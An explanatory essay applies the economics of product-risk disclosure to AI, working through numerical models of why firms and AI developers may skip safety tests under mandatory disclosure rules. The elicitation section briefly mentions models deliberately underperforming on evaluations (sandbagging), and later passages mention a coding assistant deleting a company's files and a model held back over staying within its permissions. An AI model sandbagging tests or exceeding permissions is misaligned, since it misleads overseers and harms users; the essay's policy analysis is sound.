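# Strategic ignorance in AI safety: how disclosure rules can discourage developers from testing

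## Disclosure duties and the choice not to know

Strategic ignorance is the choice not to acquire information because having it would have unwanted consequences. People avoid medical tests for this reason, just as companies can avoid safety tests. For a company, those consequences often come from disclosure rules, which require firms to tell buyers or regulators about the dangers of their products. If a rule requires a firm to report only what it knows, a firm that never ran the test can stay quiet without breaking the rule. The same problem now arises in AI policy, as lawmakers in the European Union and several US states write reporting duties for AI developers.

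Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, cite a US Food and Drug Administration rule that requires a company investigating a new drug to report any animal test result suggesting a significant risk to human subjects. A company that skips the test has no result to report. (The agency also requires companies to run certain tests, but that is a different kind of rule.) Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economics of disclosure, worry that a drug company might limit its studies of side effects if it had to disclose all the findings. If enough firms did this, Polinsky and Shavell note, the duty would be "self-defeating", because firms would have little to disclose.

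### Duties to tell and duties to test

Under mandatory disclosure, a firm must reveal all the relevant information it has, good or bad. Under voluntary disclosure, it may keep silent but may not lie. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a one-ounce diamond, who may say that it weighs at least half an ounce or say nothing, but may not say that it weighs two ounces.

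Mandatory disclosure in this sense requires a firm to disclose information only once the firm has it, while a test mandate requires the firm to test regardless of what it already knows.

Test mandates partly solve this problem. Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should make them disclose all of it, without worrying that they would choose not to look. But regulators have to know which tests to require. The US rules they cite require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test fire resistance against a flame of set intensity for 30 minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

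Knowledge-triggered duties have a different weakness, which is that someone has to prove what the firm knew. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least sometimes, since it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, which buyers and private auditors cannot do.

### Why silence ought to give a bad firm away

Buyers may not need a disclosure law. Grossman argued that a seller who knows the quality of his product will reveal it voluntarily, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result in a model of a salesman who can withhold data but can't falsify it.

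Suppose three firms sell products that would be worth $90, $60 and $30 to a buyer who knew their quality. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free. Buyers know that there is one firm of each kind, but not which is which. If all three stay silent, buyers will pay the average, $60. The best firm would lose $30 that way, so it publishes its test results. Buyers then know that the silent firms are the other two, and will pay only $45 for either product. The middle firm's product is worth $60, so it publishes too. Only the worst firm remains, and buyers will pay it $30 whether or not it publishes.

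Economists call this unraveling, and it doesn't depend on competition. Grossman's example is a monopolist who sells apples in a closed box that might hold anywhere from zero to 100. If the label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with more would have said so.

If the argument held everywhere, mandatory disclosure would cost money and reveal only what firms were going to reveal anyway. According to Dranove and Jin, the argument assumes that disclosure is free, that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence, and that sellers know their own quality completely. Real markets often don't meet these conditions. Restaurants, for instance, have not usually published their hygiene reports until a law made them.

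Milgrom openly stated the assumption that matters most for strategic ignorance. In his model, the buyer can check both the facts the salesman reports and the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Milgrom thought it would be promising to study cases where the buyer can't verify what information the salesman has, but he left that to others.

### What changes when some firms really haven't looked

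*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) includes a model in which some managers have no information, and outsiders can't tell them apart from managers who have information but withhold it.

In a larger version of the three-firm example, 200 firms sell products worth $90, 200 sell products worth $60, and 200 sell products worth $30. Half of each group have tested their products, and the other half don't know their quality. The tested firms with $90 products publish their results. The 300 untested firms have nothing to publish, and their products are worth $60 on average. If the 100 tested firms with $30 products also stay silent, buyers will pay any silent firm the average value across those 400 firms, which is $52.50. The tested firms with $60 products can prove that theirs are worth more, so they publish. Unraveling stops there because the tested firms with $30 products get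 $52.50 by staying silent and have no reason to publish.

The bad firms, in Polinsky and Shavell's phrase, "ride on the coattails" of firms that don't know. This hurts the untested firms, whose products are worth $60 on average but sell for less. They would like to prove that they are ignorant, but it is very hard to certify that a company doesn't know something. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, solves a similar example with three quality levels and shows that whenever some but not all firms are informed, only the informed firms with the worst news stay silent.

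The value of staying silent does depend on the share of firms that have tested. If 90 percent had tested, a silent firm would get only $37.50. If 10 percent had, it would get almost $59, because a bad result is easier to hide when most firms haven't tested.

Markets differ a lot in how much people can infer from missing information. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, report that only about half of US municipal bonds have a credit rating, so an investor can't infer much from a missing one. The Energy Star efficiency label covers 96 percent of the US dishwasher market, so a missing label ought to make a buyer wonder why. Smith makes a similar distinction between kinds of information. Outsiders can't predict when clinical trials will produce results, so a drug company that discloses nothing may not have any results yet. He finds it much harder to see how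 a firm could know nothing worthwhile about its own earnings.

In Dye's model, chance determines which firms are informed. Strategic ignorance becomes possible when firms can choose whether to test, and a disclosure duty changes their incentive to do so. Suppose the law requires every firm that tests to publish its results, and the authorities enforce it perfectly. Only untested firms then stay silent, so buyers have no reason to suspect a silent firm of hiding anything, and they pay it the full average of $60. A firm whose test would come back bad gets $60 if it doesn't run the test and $30 if it does. Firms don't know their results in advance, so the full calculation is more complicated, but Polinsky and Shavell worked it out and found that firms gather less information when they must disclose it.

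### Four firms with no bad news

From outside, very different firms can look the same. Picture four of them, none of which has ever published an alarming test result.

A firm is strategically ignorant if it can afford a test but skips it because it doesn't want to know the result. A firm that skips the test because it is too expensive is not strategically ignorant, since it would have done the same without a disclosure law and would start testing if the price fell. The difference is whether the firm would have tested if it could have kept the result to itself. Conduct alone rarely settles that, because both firms skip the test and both can truthfully say that testing costs money. A disclosure duty can give a firm a motive to stay ignorant, but the motive doesn't prove that the firm acted on it.

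People can want to avoid information even when no law gives them a reason to. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises experiments in which one person divides money with another and can choose not to learn how the division affects the other person. Participants use this uncertainty as an excuse to make selfish choices while appearing fair. A manager who would rather not know about a risk may similarly want to protect their self-image as much as the company's share price.

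The third firm tests weakly. It picks a test that its product will probably pass, stops early, or assigns the work to someone who has only a week for it. It then reports the result honestly, which satisfies the duty to disclose. The firm may have tested weakly to save money, through inexperience or on purpose, so its motive is again unclear. Weak testing can also mislead people more than no test would, because a clean result looks like evidence of safety.

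The fourth firm tests thoroughly and hides what it finds. It is the only one of the four that breaks a rule requiring firms only to report what they know. The best-known corporate scandals are of this kind. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recount how tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while campaigning to cast doubt on them, and how energy companies accurately modeled global warming from the 1960s to the 1980s while stressing uncertainty in public. They add that they don't mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. These cases are not examples of strategic ignorance, because the tobacco and energy companies did the research and knew a great deal.

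People who withhold information sometimes reveal later that they had it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes cases where investors learn bad news from another source, and managers then produce information, which they evidently had all along, showing that things are less bad than feared. Someone who never had the information can't be exposed in this way.

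### How AI developers find out what a model can do

AI developers can say "we never looked" more believably than companies in many other industries, because nobody designs a model's abilities one by one. The abilities emerge as developers train the model on large amounts of data. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write in *Declare and Justify* that developers discover a system's abilities only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to reveal them. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who called predicting a model's capabilities before training "a fun guessing game".

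The main way to learn about a model's risks is an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do. In Barnett and Thiergart's account, evaluators first work out how a model could cause harm, for example by helping someone break into computer networks. They then design a proxy task, a safer stand-in such as an attack on a practice system, and try to get the model to do it. If the model succeeds, the developer is supposed to act, perhaps by holding back the release until it has dealt with the risk. So a bad result can be expensive for a developer even where no law makes it publish anything.

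Evaluation results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full abilities. A model that fails a task at first may manage it with better instructions, extra tools or further training, and a model with safety training may refuse a task it could do. Barnett and Thiergart therefore suggest that evaluators testing for misuse may need versions without the safety training, and the ability to train the model further. With too little elicitation, a dangerous model appears safe. The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. These problems make weak testing easy to do and hard to spot, since two developers can run an evaluation with the same name and put in very different amounts of effort.

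A risk assessment is the developer's documented judgment of a model's dangers, based on evaluations and other evidence. In a published model report, often called a system card or model card, the developer describes the model, its tests and its safeguards. A danger can go unreported in three ways. The developer may never run the evaluation, may run it but give the result little weight in the assessment, or may assess the danger properly but leave it out of the report.

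Current writing on AI policy deals mostly with results that developers withhold, not tests they choose not to run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates gaps in scientific understanding from "information asymmetries", things that developers know and outsiders don't, including how models performed on internal evaluations. A test that a developer could run but doesn't fits neither category well, because the science is adequate and the developer doesn't know the result either. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise thought that, without legal protection, actors may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks. These reasons for hiding a result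 could also discourage a developer from running the test, but they aren't evidence that any developer has skipped one.

Dye's argument suggests an easy way to narrow the possible explanations for a developer's silence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out four levels of publicity for a review of a developer's models: no public information, a statement only that the review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to let evaluators in, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether a review took place. A statement that it did contains no findings, but it prevents the developer from claiming ignorance about whatever the review covered. If the developer then withholds the results, outsiders have a reason to suspect the worst.

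## What a test is worth to the firm under each disclosure rule

A firm must decide whether to test before it knows the result, so it compares the average price it would get after testing with the price it would get untested. In the three-firm example, under a law that makes every tested firm publish its result, an untested firm sells its product for $60. A firm that tests is equally likely to get $90, $60 or $30, which also averages $60, so it won't pay anything for a test. Georgiadis reaches the same conclusion for a version with two levels of quality in *Module 13*, a set of lecture notes on information economics.

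The example leaves out that firms usually respond to a test result by changing their prices and how much they sell. Polinsky and Shavell include this response in their model, where a test is worth something to the firm even if the firm must publish whatever it finds.

### The firm that must publish

In the model, each firm makes a different product, which may harm its buyers. The harm, h, is an average per unit sold, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $4,000 injury counts as $4. At first, firms and buyers know only how likely each level of harm is. A firm can pay k to learn h exactly, and can then prove it to buyers, perhaps by having an independent body vouch for the test. The cost k varies from firm to firm. Buyers can't see k or whether a firm has tested.

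Each buyer wants at most one unit and buys if it is worth at least the price plus the harm they expect to suffer. So each extra dollar of expected harm lowers the most a buyer will pay by a dollar.

To put numbers on this, suppose that buyers' values range evenly from $0 to $10 and that production is free. The harm is either $0 or $4, with equal chances. If buyers expect harm h, the firm does best by charging (10 − h)/2, and its profit per potential buyer is

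π(h) = (10 − h)² / 40

If buyers know the product is safe, the firm charges $5, sells to half of them and earns $2.50 per potential buyer. If they know it does $4 of harm, the firm charges $3, sells to 30 percent and earns $0.90. If the firm hasn't tested, buyers expect the average harm of $2. The firm then charges $4, sells to 40 percent and earns $1.60.

Under mandatory disclosure, the private value of a test is

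E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

where E stands for the average. The first term is the firm's average profit if it tests and publishes, and the second is its profit if buyers assume the average harm. Here that is $1.70 minus $1.60, or 10 cents per potential buyer. For a firm with a million potential buyers, the test is worth $100,000.

The firm gains from testing even though good and bad results are equally likely and it has to publish both. Polinsky and Shavell's proof shows why. Suppose the firm tests but keeps selling to the same 40 percent of people. It can charge them $6 if the product turns out safe and only $2 if it turns out harmful. The average price is still $4, so on average the firm earns what it would have earned without the test. It can then earn 10 cents more in either case by changing its price. If the product is safe, cutting the price from $6 to $5 brings in more customers and raises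 profit from $2.40 to $2.50. If the product is harmful, raising the price from $2 to $3 loses some customers but raises profit from $0.80 to $0.90.

This works because the firm can adjust to bad news by selling somewhat less. If a bad result could stop it from selling at all, its profits would follow a different curve, and it might lose money even on a free test.

Suppose test costs are spread evenly from $0 to $1 per potential buyer. Under the disclosure duty, a firm tests if its cost is no more than 10 cents, so 10 percent of firms still test. Half of those get bad news, so 5 percent of all firms publish a bad result.

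Even so, fewer firms test than should. Polinsky and Shavell measure the social value of a test by assuming that everyone who values the product at more than its production cost plus its harm gets one. By that measure, a test in this market is worth 20 cents, so 20 percent of firms should test. If firms keep charging their usual prices, it is worth 15 cents. The firm gets only half of the 20 cents because it charges everyone the same price, including the keenest buyers, who would have paid more. Polinsky and Shavell show that a test's value to the firm is always half its social value when demand is linear, as it is here.

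A test can also be worth more to the firm than to society. In another example, 90 percent of buyers value the product at $5 and the rest at $7, and the harm is usually $4 but sometimes $6. A test there is worth 22 cents to the firm and 18 cents to society, because knowing the harm helps the firm get more money out of the $7 buyers. That extra money is only a transfer from buyers to the firm, so it doesn't count as a gain to society.

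### The firm that may keep quiet

Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with a bad result can withhold it and look like a firm that never tested, as in Dye's model. The firm then loses only what it spent on the test.

The private value of a test is therefore the expected gain from good results alone. In the example, a good result comes up half the time and raises profit from whatever a silent firm earns to $2.50. If z is the harm that buyers expect from a silent firm, the test is worth

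½ × [2.50 − π(z)]

Some silent firms never tested, and their products do $2 of harm on average. Others tested and are hiding a harm of $4. Polinsky and Shavell write q for the share of silent firms that never tested, and the belief of a sensible buyer is then

z = q × E[h] + (1 − q) × E[h, given that h is bad enough to hide]

The value of q depends on how many firms test, which depends on z, what buyers think of silence.

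One way to solve it is to start with naive buyers who expect $2 of harm from a silent firm. A test is then worth 45 cents, so 45 percent of firms test, and half of those get bad news and say nothing. Buyers who noticed this would raise their estimate to $2.58. A silent firm would then earn less, so a test would be worth 56 cents and more firms would test. The process settles when about 62 percent of firms test and buyers expect $2.90 of harm from a silent firm. At that point a silent firm earns $1.26, so a test is worth half the difference between $2.50 and $1.26, or 62 cents, which is just enough to make 62 percent of firms test.

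Polinsky and Shavell prove that a self-consistent belief of this kind always exists, though some markets may have more than one. In this market, about 31 percent of firms publish good news, 31 percent hide bad news and 38 percent have never tested.

The test is worth 10 cents to the firm under mandatory disclosure and 62 cents under voluntary disclosure. Part of the increase comes from the freedom to hide a bad result, which raises the earnings of a firm that finds its product harmful from $0.90 to $1.26. That happens half the time, so it adds 18 cents on average. The other 34 cents comes from the drop in what a firm earns if it doesn't test. Under mandatory disclosure, buyers know that a silent firm hasn't tested, and it earns $1.60. Under voluntary disclosure, they suspect it of hiding a bad result, and it earns $1.26.

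With these numbers, buyers' suspicion of untested firms therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Under voluntary disclosure, firms in this market test mainly because buyers think badly of those that show no test results, and less because they can hide bad results.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm | $0.10 | $0.62 |
| Firms that test | 10% | 62% |
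| Firms that publish good news | 5% | 31% |
| Firms that publish bad news | 5% | none |
| Firms that hide bad news | none | 31% |
| Harm buyers expect from a silent firm | $2.00 | $2.90 |
| Spending on tests, per potential buyer | $0.005 | $0.19 |
| Welfare after test costs, per potential buyer | $2.41 | $2.28 |

The figures for mandatory disclosure assume that every firm obeys the rule. If some firms can get away with hiding results, the figures also depend on inspections and fines.

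### Which rule leaves people better off

Welfare in the table means the product's value to the people who buy it, minus the harm it does them and the cost of making and testing it. It is 13 cents higher under mandatory disclosure because firms spend less on tests, not because bad results come out. Before test costs, welfare is higher under voluntary disclosure, at $2.47 against $2.42, because many more buyers learn that a product is safe. But firms under voluntary disclosure spend 19 cents per potential buyer on tests, and more than three times as many firms test as should.

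The firms test too much because part of each firm's gain comes at the expense of others. When one more firm tests, buyers have slightly more reason to distrust firms that disclose nothing, and those firms lose some sales. Golding (1982), in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, found something similar in an early model written at the US Federal Trade Commission. In that model, firms under voluntary disclosure never test too little and may test too much. A test mandate could raise or lower welfare, depending on whether it led firms to improve their products enough to justify the cost of the tests.

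A small change to the example reverses the ranking. Suppose every firm can test for 12 cents per potential buyer. Under mandatory disclosure, which requires firms to publish their test results, a test is worth only 10 cents, so no firm tests, buyers learn nothing, and welfare is $2.40. Under voluntary disclosure a test is worth at least 45 cents, so every firm tests. Buyers know that every firm has tested, so they infer that a firm that publishes no result is bad. They are then fully informed, and welfare is $2.43 after the cost of the tests.

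This case makes a disclosure duty look about as bad as it can, and it depends on the test costing between 10 and 15 cents. Below 10 cents, every firm tests under either rule. Above 15 cents, the test costs more than the information is worth to society, so society is better off if the duty discourages firms from testing.

Two examples from Polinsky and Shavell also favor opposite rules. Both use the market with $5 and $7 buyers, and half the firms can test for 20 cents while the rest would have to pay a dollar. If the chance of the lower harm is 80 percent, welfare is 79 cents under mandatory disclosure and 70 cents under voluntary disclosure. If the chance is only 25 percent, a test is worth 17.5 cents to a firm that must publish the result and about 22 cents to one that may withhold it. Since the cheaper test costs 20 cents, firms run it only under voluntary disclosure, and welfare is then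 higher under that rule, at 16.3 cents compared with 15. Polinsky and Shavell looked for a simple condition that a regulator could use to identify which kind of market it faced, but didn't find one.

Besides welfare in this sense, a regulator might also want dangerous products to be identified in public. Mandatory disclosure exposes 5 percent of firms, while voluntary disclosure exposes none. But under voluntary disclosure, 31 percent of firms privately know that their product does harm. In Polinsky and Shavell's model they can't do anything useful with that knowledge, though real firms might quietly fix the problem or keep selling the product. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) finds that voluntary disclosure becomes more attractive when sellers can use what they learn to improve a property before they sell it.

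Buyers may also be able to use a test result, for instance by taking a drug only with meals or driving more slowly in snow. Polinsky and Shavell say this would give firms more reason to test and to publish. But firms would still hide results that were bad enough, and either disclosure rule could be the better one.

### Why sellers differ from buyers

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) worked out parts of this much earlier in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, which looked at tests that cost nothing. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers assume that a silent firm has a bad result because it could have tested for free, so the firm may as well test and hope for a good one. If firms must publish their results, buyers can take silence to mean that a firm has not tested, and a firm that thinks a bad result is too likely can stay untested.

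Farrell (1985), in *Voluntary disclosure*, and Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, both observed that people have more reason to look for information if they don't have to share it. According to Polinsky and Shavell, neither showed that the extra information could leave society better off. The benefit isn't obvious, because people who are allowed to keep quiet will hide bad news.

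Shavell separated information that makes things more valuable from "mere foreknowledge", and sellers from buyers. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information as a Hold-up Problem* (Schweizer, 2013) retells two cases from Cicero that help show why this matters. In one, a merchant bringing grain to Rhodes during a famine knows that other grain ships are on their way. His knowledge doesn't bring the ships any sooner, but it lets him charge more until they arrive. This is foreknowledge, and society has little reason to encourage people to spend money on getting it.

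In the other case, someone is selling a piece of metal he thinks is brass, but the buyer knows it is gold. If the buyer had to say so, the seller would ask for the price of gold. A buyer who expected that would never pay for an assay, and the gold might be used as brass. Shavell concluded that buyers may need the right to keep quiet, because otherwise they won't look for information that is useful to society.

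Sellers don't need that right in the same way. A seller who tests his own metal and finds gold can charge for it, even if the law makes him publish every result. In Shavell's model, mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers, and voluntary disclosure leads to too much testing. The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model are sellers, and so are AI developers, so Shavell's case for mandatory disclosure is stronger for them.

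But Shavell's sellers get the full benefit of a good result because they make the buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer, while Polinsky and Shavell's firm gets only half of it in the straight-line case. Mandatory disclosure therefore produces the right amount of testing in the older model and usually too little in the newer one.

### What changes when buyers can bargain

*Incentives to Acquire Information under Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure* (Schweizer, 2017) bases its challenge on the same weak point. Many contracts are negotiated, and the side that paid for the information has to share the gains. Under mandatory disclosure, a party with half the bargaining power gets half the social value of a test, so it tests too little. Economists call this a hold-up problem, because the party has already spent the money when bargaining starts.

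Under voluntary disclosure, the outcome depends on which party the information affects. In the 2013 version, Schweizer calls acquiring information "selfish" when the result affects only what the deal is worth to the party that acquired it, as when a buyer surveys land to see whether it suits a factory he wants to build. Acquisition is "cooperative" when the result matters only to the other party, as when a manufacturer tests whether its product will hurt the customer.

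Schweizer's clearest results are for products that nobody would buy without information. In the selfish case, voluntary disclosure gives the firm more reason to test than mandatory disclosure does, but less than is ideal. It therefore doesn't lead to too much testing, whereas in Shavell's model it did. In the cooperative case, voluntary disclosure gives the firm no more reason to test than mandatory disclosure does, and possibly less.

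In the cooperative case, suppose a scanner costs $60,000 to make and is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It is worth $100,000 to a hospital if it is safe and nothing if it isn't. Its average value is $50,000, which is less than it costs to make, so the hospital won't buy it untested. A test that shows it to be safe creates a gain of $40,000, which the two sides split equally. The manufacturer has a half chance of getting $20,000, so the test is worth $10,000 to it. The right to hide a bad result adds nothing, because the hospital won't buy the scanner if the manufacturer doesn't disclose a result.

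In Polinsky and Shavell's market, people buy untested products, and a firm can profit from passing as untested. In Schweizer's model, if buyers would accept an untested product, either disclosure rule can make a test worth more to the firm, unless the seller has all the bargaining power. A disclosure duty is therefore most likely to discourage testing where customers are willing to buy untested products. If customers insist on seeing results, the firm has to test whether or not it is required to publish them.

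These models also assume that firms start out knowing no more than their buyers. Bar-Gill and Porat drop this assumption. They imagine a homeowner who has lived in her house for ten years and suspects there is water under the foundations. She could hire a surveyor, but she would have to show the buyer the report.

Under mandatory disclosure, an owner who suspects water damage skips the survey so that buyers will assume she is one of the many who never bothered to get one. Owners who are fairly sure that their houses are dry pay for surveys, partly to distinguish themselves from owners like her. This is a bad outcome if the main use of a survey is to find and fix water damage, because the owners who order surveys are less likely to have any.

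Even under mandatory disclosure, buyers would then count silence against the firm. Polinsky and Shavell concede in a footnote that buyers would infer more than average harm from a decision not to test. That makes ignorance less attractive, but it also means that the firms most tempted by it are the ones with the most harm to find. Mandatory disclosure still does better than voluntary disclosure in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, though the ranking can reverse when, for example, some owners face much higher survey costs than others.

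They also point out that voluntary disclosure turns into mandatory disclosure if a buyer can ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" and the law makes the seller answer truthfully. To keep the two rules distinct, the law would have to let the seller lie in answer to that one question.

### When the firm pays for the harm

So far buyers have borne the harm themselves. Polinsky and Shavell also ask what happens when injured buyers can sue.

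Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, courts set the standard at the level of care that minimizes the total cost of harm and precautions. Paying for the harm would cost a firm more than meeting the standard, so every firm meets it and none is liable. Buyers still bear the remaining harm and deduct it from what they will pay. The earlier results therefore all hold, including the lower value of a test under mandatory disclosure.

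This result applies only to negligence in making the product, when firms choose their level of care before they test. Courts can also hold a firm liable for failing to warn people or to investigate, which changes the incentives.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. Buyers expect full compensation, so they don't care whether the harm is $0 or $4, and disclosing a test result doesn't change demand. The firm therefore gains nothing by hiding a result, and the two disclosure rules become equivalent.

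The firm still has a reason to test, because it now pays for the harm. In the example, a firm that knows its product is safe charges $5, a firm that knows it will pay $4 per unit in compensation charges $7, and an untested firm charges $6. Their profits are the same as under mandatory disclosure ($2.50, $0.90 and $1.60), so a test is again worth 10 cents and 10 percent of firms test. The same number of people buy each product, so welfare is again $2.41. A bad test result reaches buyers as a higher price, and no regulator has to find out whether the firm is hiding a report.

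Strict liability works even better if buyers can protect themselves. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the law would deny compensation to careless buyers, so buyers would still have a reason to take precautions. A firm would then want to publish even bad results, because they would help its customers take the right precautions and so reduce the compensation it owed.

Even under strict liability, testing stays below the 20 percent that society would want. The rules are equivalent only if customers are fully compensated. If customers expect to recover only half their losses, they will deduct the other half from what they're willing to pay, so the firm can again gain by staying silent.

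### When the harm falls on strangers

Buyers can discipline a firm in these models because they bear the harm themselves. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010), a survey of the theory, describes an ideal case in which buyers know the risk and can see how much care the firm takes. They subtract any loss they expect to bear from the price they'll pay, so the firm pays for the harm through a lower price even if nobody can sue it. In that case, the best rule is no liability, because it saves legal costs.

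These results don't hold if the product harms someone other than the buyer. Suppose the harm in the example falls on strangers and buyers ignore it. The firm charges $5, sells to half the potential buyers and earns $2.50 per potential buyer, whether the harm is $0 or $4 and whether or not anyone has measured it. A test is worth nothing to the firm under either rule, because buyers don't respond to good results or to silence, and so the unraveling never starts. The firm also sells to more people than it did when the harm fell on buyers, 50 percent of potential buyers rather than 40. The strangers lose an average of $1 per potential buyer.

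If the firm were strictly liable to the strangers, the harm would again be one of its costs, and the test would again be worth 10 cents under both rules. This works only if the strangers can prove what hurt them and the firm has enough money to pay. A firm whose product could do more damage than the firm is worth doesn't face the full cost of a disaster, so a test that would reveal the risk is worth less to it.

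Without liability, a disclosure duty can still influence the firm through regulators, investors or customers who care about harm to others. But they may punish a bad result more than they reward a good one. A regulator can delay a product after a bad result, while a good result may do little for sales if the danger was to people other than the buyers.

Many of the harms that worry people about AI are of this kind. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may not be a customer of the developer. The criminal is a customer, but won't pay less for a model that can help with break-ins. Other failures do harm customers, such as when a coding assistant deletes a company's files, and Polinsky and Shavell's economic model fits those cases better.

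The line between buyers and strangers can be hard to draw. Daughety and Reinganum cite an example from the legal scholars Goldberg and Zipursky, in which a smoker's family breathes the smoke at home. Whether the family members count as strangers depends on how much the smoker considers them when buying cigarettes.

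## When even a free test costs the firm money

In Polinsky and Shavell's market, a test was worth 10 cents per potential buyer even to a firm that had to publish the result, because the firm could adjust its price after seeing the result. An AI developer may not be able to adjust in this way if a regulator can hold back its model. In that case, the developer can lose money on average by testing, even if the test is free.

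### Why testing doesn't improve the average belief

Suppose that outsiders (regulators, customers and investors) see a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that the developer knows no more than they do. A test catches 80 percent of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. The developer must publish the result.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and 160 of those fail the test. So do 80 of the 800 safe models. That makes 240 failures, two-thirds of them dangerous. Of the 760 models that pass, 40 are dangerous, or 5.3 percent. Testing therefore has a 24 percent chance of raising outsiders' belief in danger to 66.7 percent, and a 76 percent chance of lowering it to 5.3 percent. The average is

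0.24 × 66.7% + 0.76 × 5.3% = 20%

which is where they started. A more accurate test would give the same average, because testing sorts the models into two groups without changing how many are dangerous. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, call this a fundamental property of Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise probabilities when new evidence comes in. Anyone who expects a test to leave them more worried on average should be more worried already.

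So this developer can't expect a test to make it look safer on average. But the test will move outsiders' belief away from 20 percent in one direction or the other, and the developer may gain or lose from that. If b is outsiders' belief in danger and π(b) is the developer's profit, a free test is worth

E[π(b)] − π(E[b])

This is the market model's formula, with belief in danger in place of harm. The table applies it to three smooth curves and two cut-off rules. Profits are in millions of dollars, and b is in percentage points.

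| How profit depends on belief | Untested (b = 20) | Passes (b = 5.3) | Fails (b = 66.7) | Average if tested | Value of a free test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line: 100 − b | 80 | 94.7 | 33.3 | 80 | 0 |
| Convex: (100 − b)² / 100 | 64 | 89.8 | 11.1 | 70.9 | +6.9 |
| Concave: 100 − b² / 100 | 96 | 99.7 | 55.6 | 89.1 | −6.9 |
| Release unless b is above 50 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 90.4 | −9.6 |
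| Release only if b is below 10 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 90.4 | +30.4 |

If profit falls in a straight line as the news gets worse, the possible gain and loss from testing cancel out. If the curve is convex, each further bit of bad news lowers profit by less than the last, so the developer gains from testing, as Polinsky and Shavell's firms do.

If the curve is concave, the firm loses little from small doubts and a lot from large ones. A developer might face such a curve if its customers would ignore a 10 percent risk but leave at 60 percent. Kartik and colleagues note that someone with such a payoff curve can't gain by supplying evidence if both sides start with the same beliefs.

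### Release or delay

Because a regulator either allows or blocks a release, the developer's profit jumps at the cut-off between the two decisions. Suppose the developer earns $100 million if it releases the model now, and $60 million if it has to fix the model and release it later.

Under a lenient rule, the regulator allows release unless the chance that a model is dangerous is above 50 percent. An untested model has a 20 percent chance, so the developer releases it and earns $100 million. If the developer tests, the model has a 24 percent chance of failing, which would cost the developer $40 million of that. Its average earnings fall to $90.4 million, so the free test costs it $9.6 million. Passing would lower outsiders' estimate of the danger from 20 percent to 5.3 percent, but the developer gains nothing from this because it already has permission to release.

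Under a cautious rule, the regulator allows release only if the chance of danger is below 10 percent. A developer that doesn't test has to wait, and earns $60 million. Testing gives it a 76 percent chance of releasing now, so it again averages $90.4 million, which is $30.4 million more than it earns without the test. It loses no money by failing, because it would have had to wait anyway.

A tested developer earns the same under both rules. They differ only in how they treat a model that nobody has tested.

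A developer that refuses the free test under the lenient rule is clearly choosing strategic ignorance, because the test would cost the developer nothing if it could hide a bad result.

### When the developer pays for the harm

Now suppose that a developer that releases a dangerous model must pay damages of D million dollars, and that a delayed model is safe by the time it comes out. Under the lenient rule, an untested developer has a 20 percent chance of paying. A tested one pays only if the model is dangerous and passes anyway, which happens 4 percent of the time. The value of the free test becomes

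−9.6 + 0.16 × D

so testing pays once D exceeds 60.

If D is 60, the developer would be willing to hold back a failed model without an order from the regulator. A failed model has a two-thirds chance of being dangerous, so releasing it would cost $40 million in expected damages, the same amount the developer loses by waiting. The regulator's order costs the developer nothing if D is higher, because it would want to wait anyway. If D is lower, the developer would rather release the model, and it avoids the test so that nobody can stop the release. A free test can't hurt a developer that can do what it likes with the result, unless others treat the developer differently because of what the test found.

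Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a related distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. In the example, a disclosure duty discourages testing when the developer would be required to hold the model back but isn't willing to.

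Developers sometimes hold back models after testing them. OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 over concerns about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). Such faults could have hurt OpenAI's own customers, so the company probably had commercial reasons to wait.

Higher damages (D) don't always make a test more valuable. The test's value peaks at $22.4 million when D is 200 and then declines. Above 200, an untested developer would rather delay than take the risk, and it tests in the hope that a pass will let it release sooner. Above 760, the developer would delay even after a pass, so the test is worth nothing.

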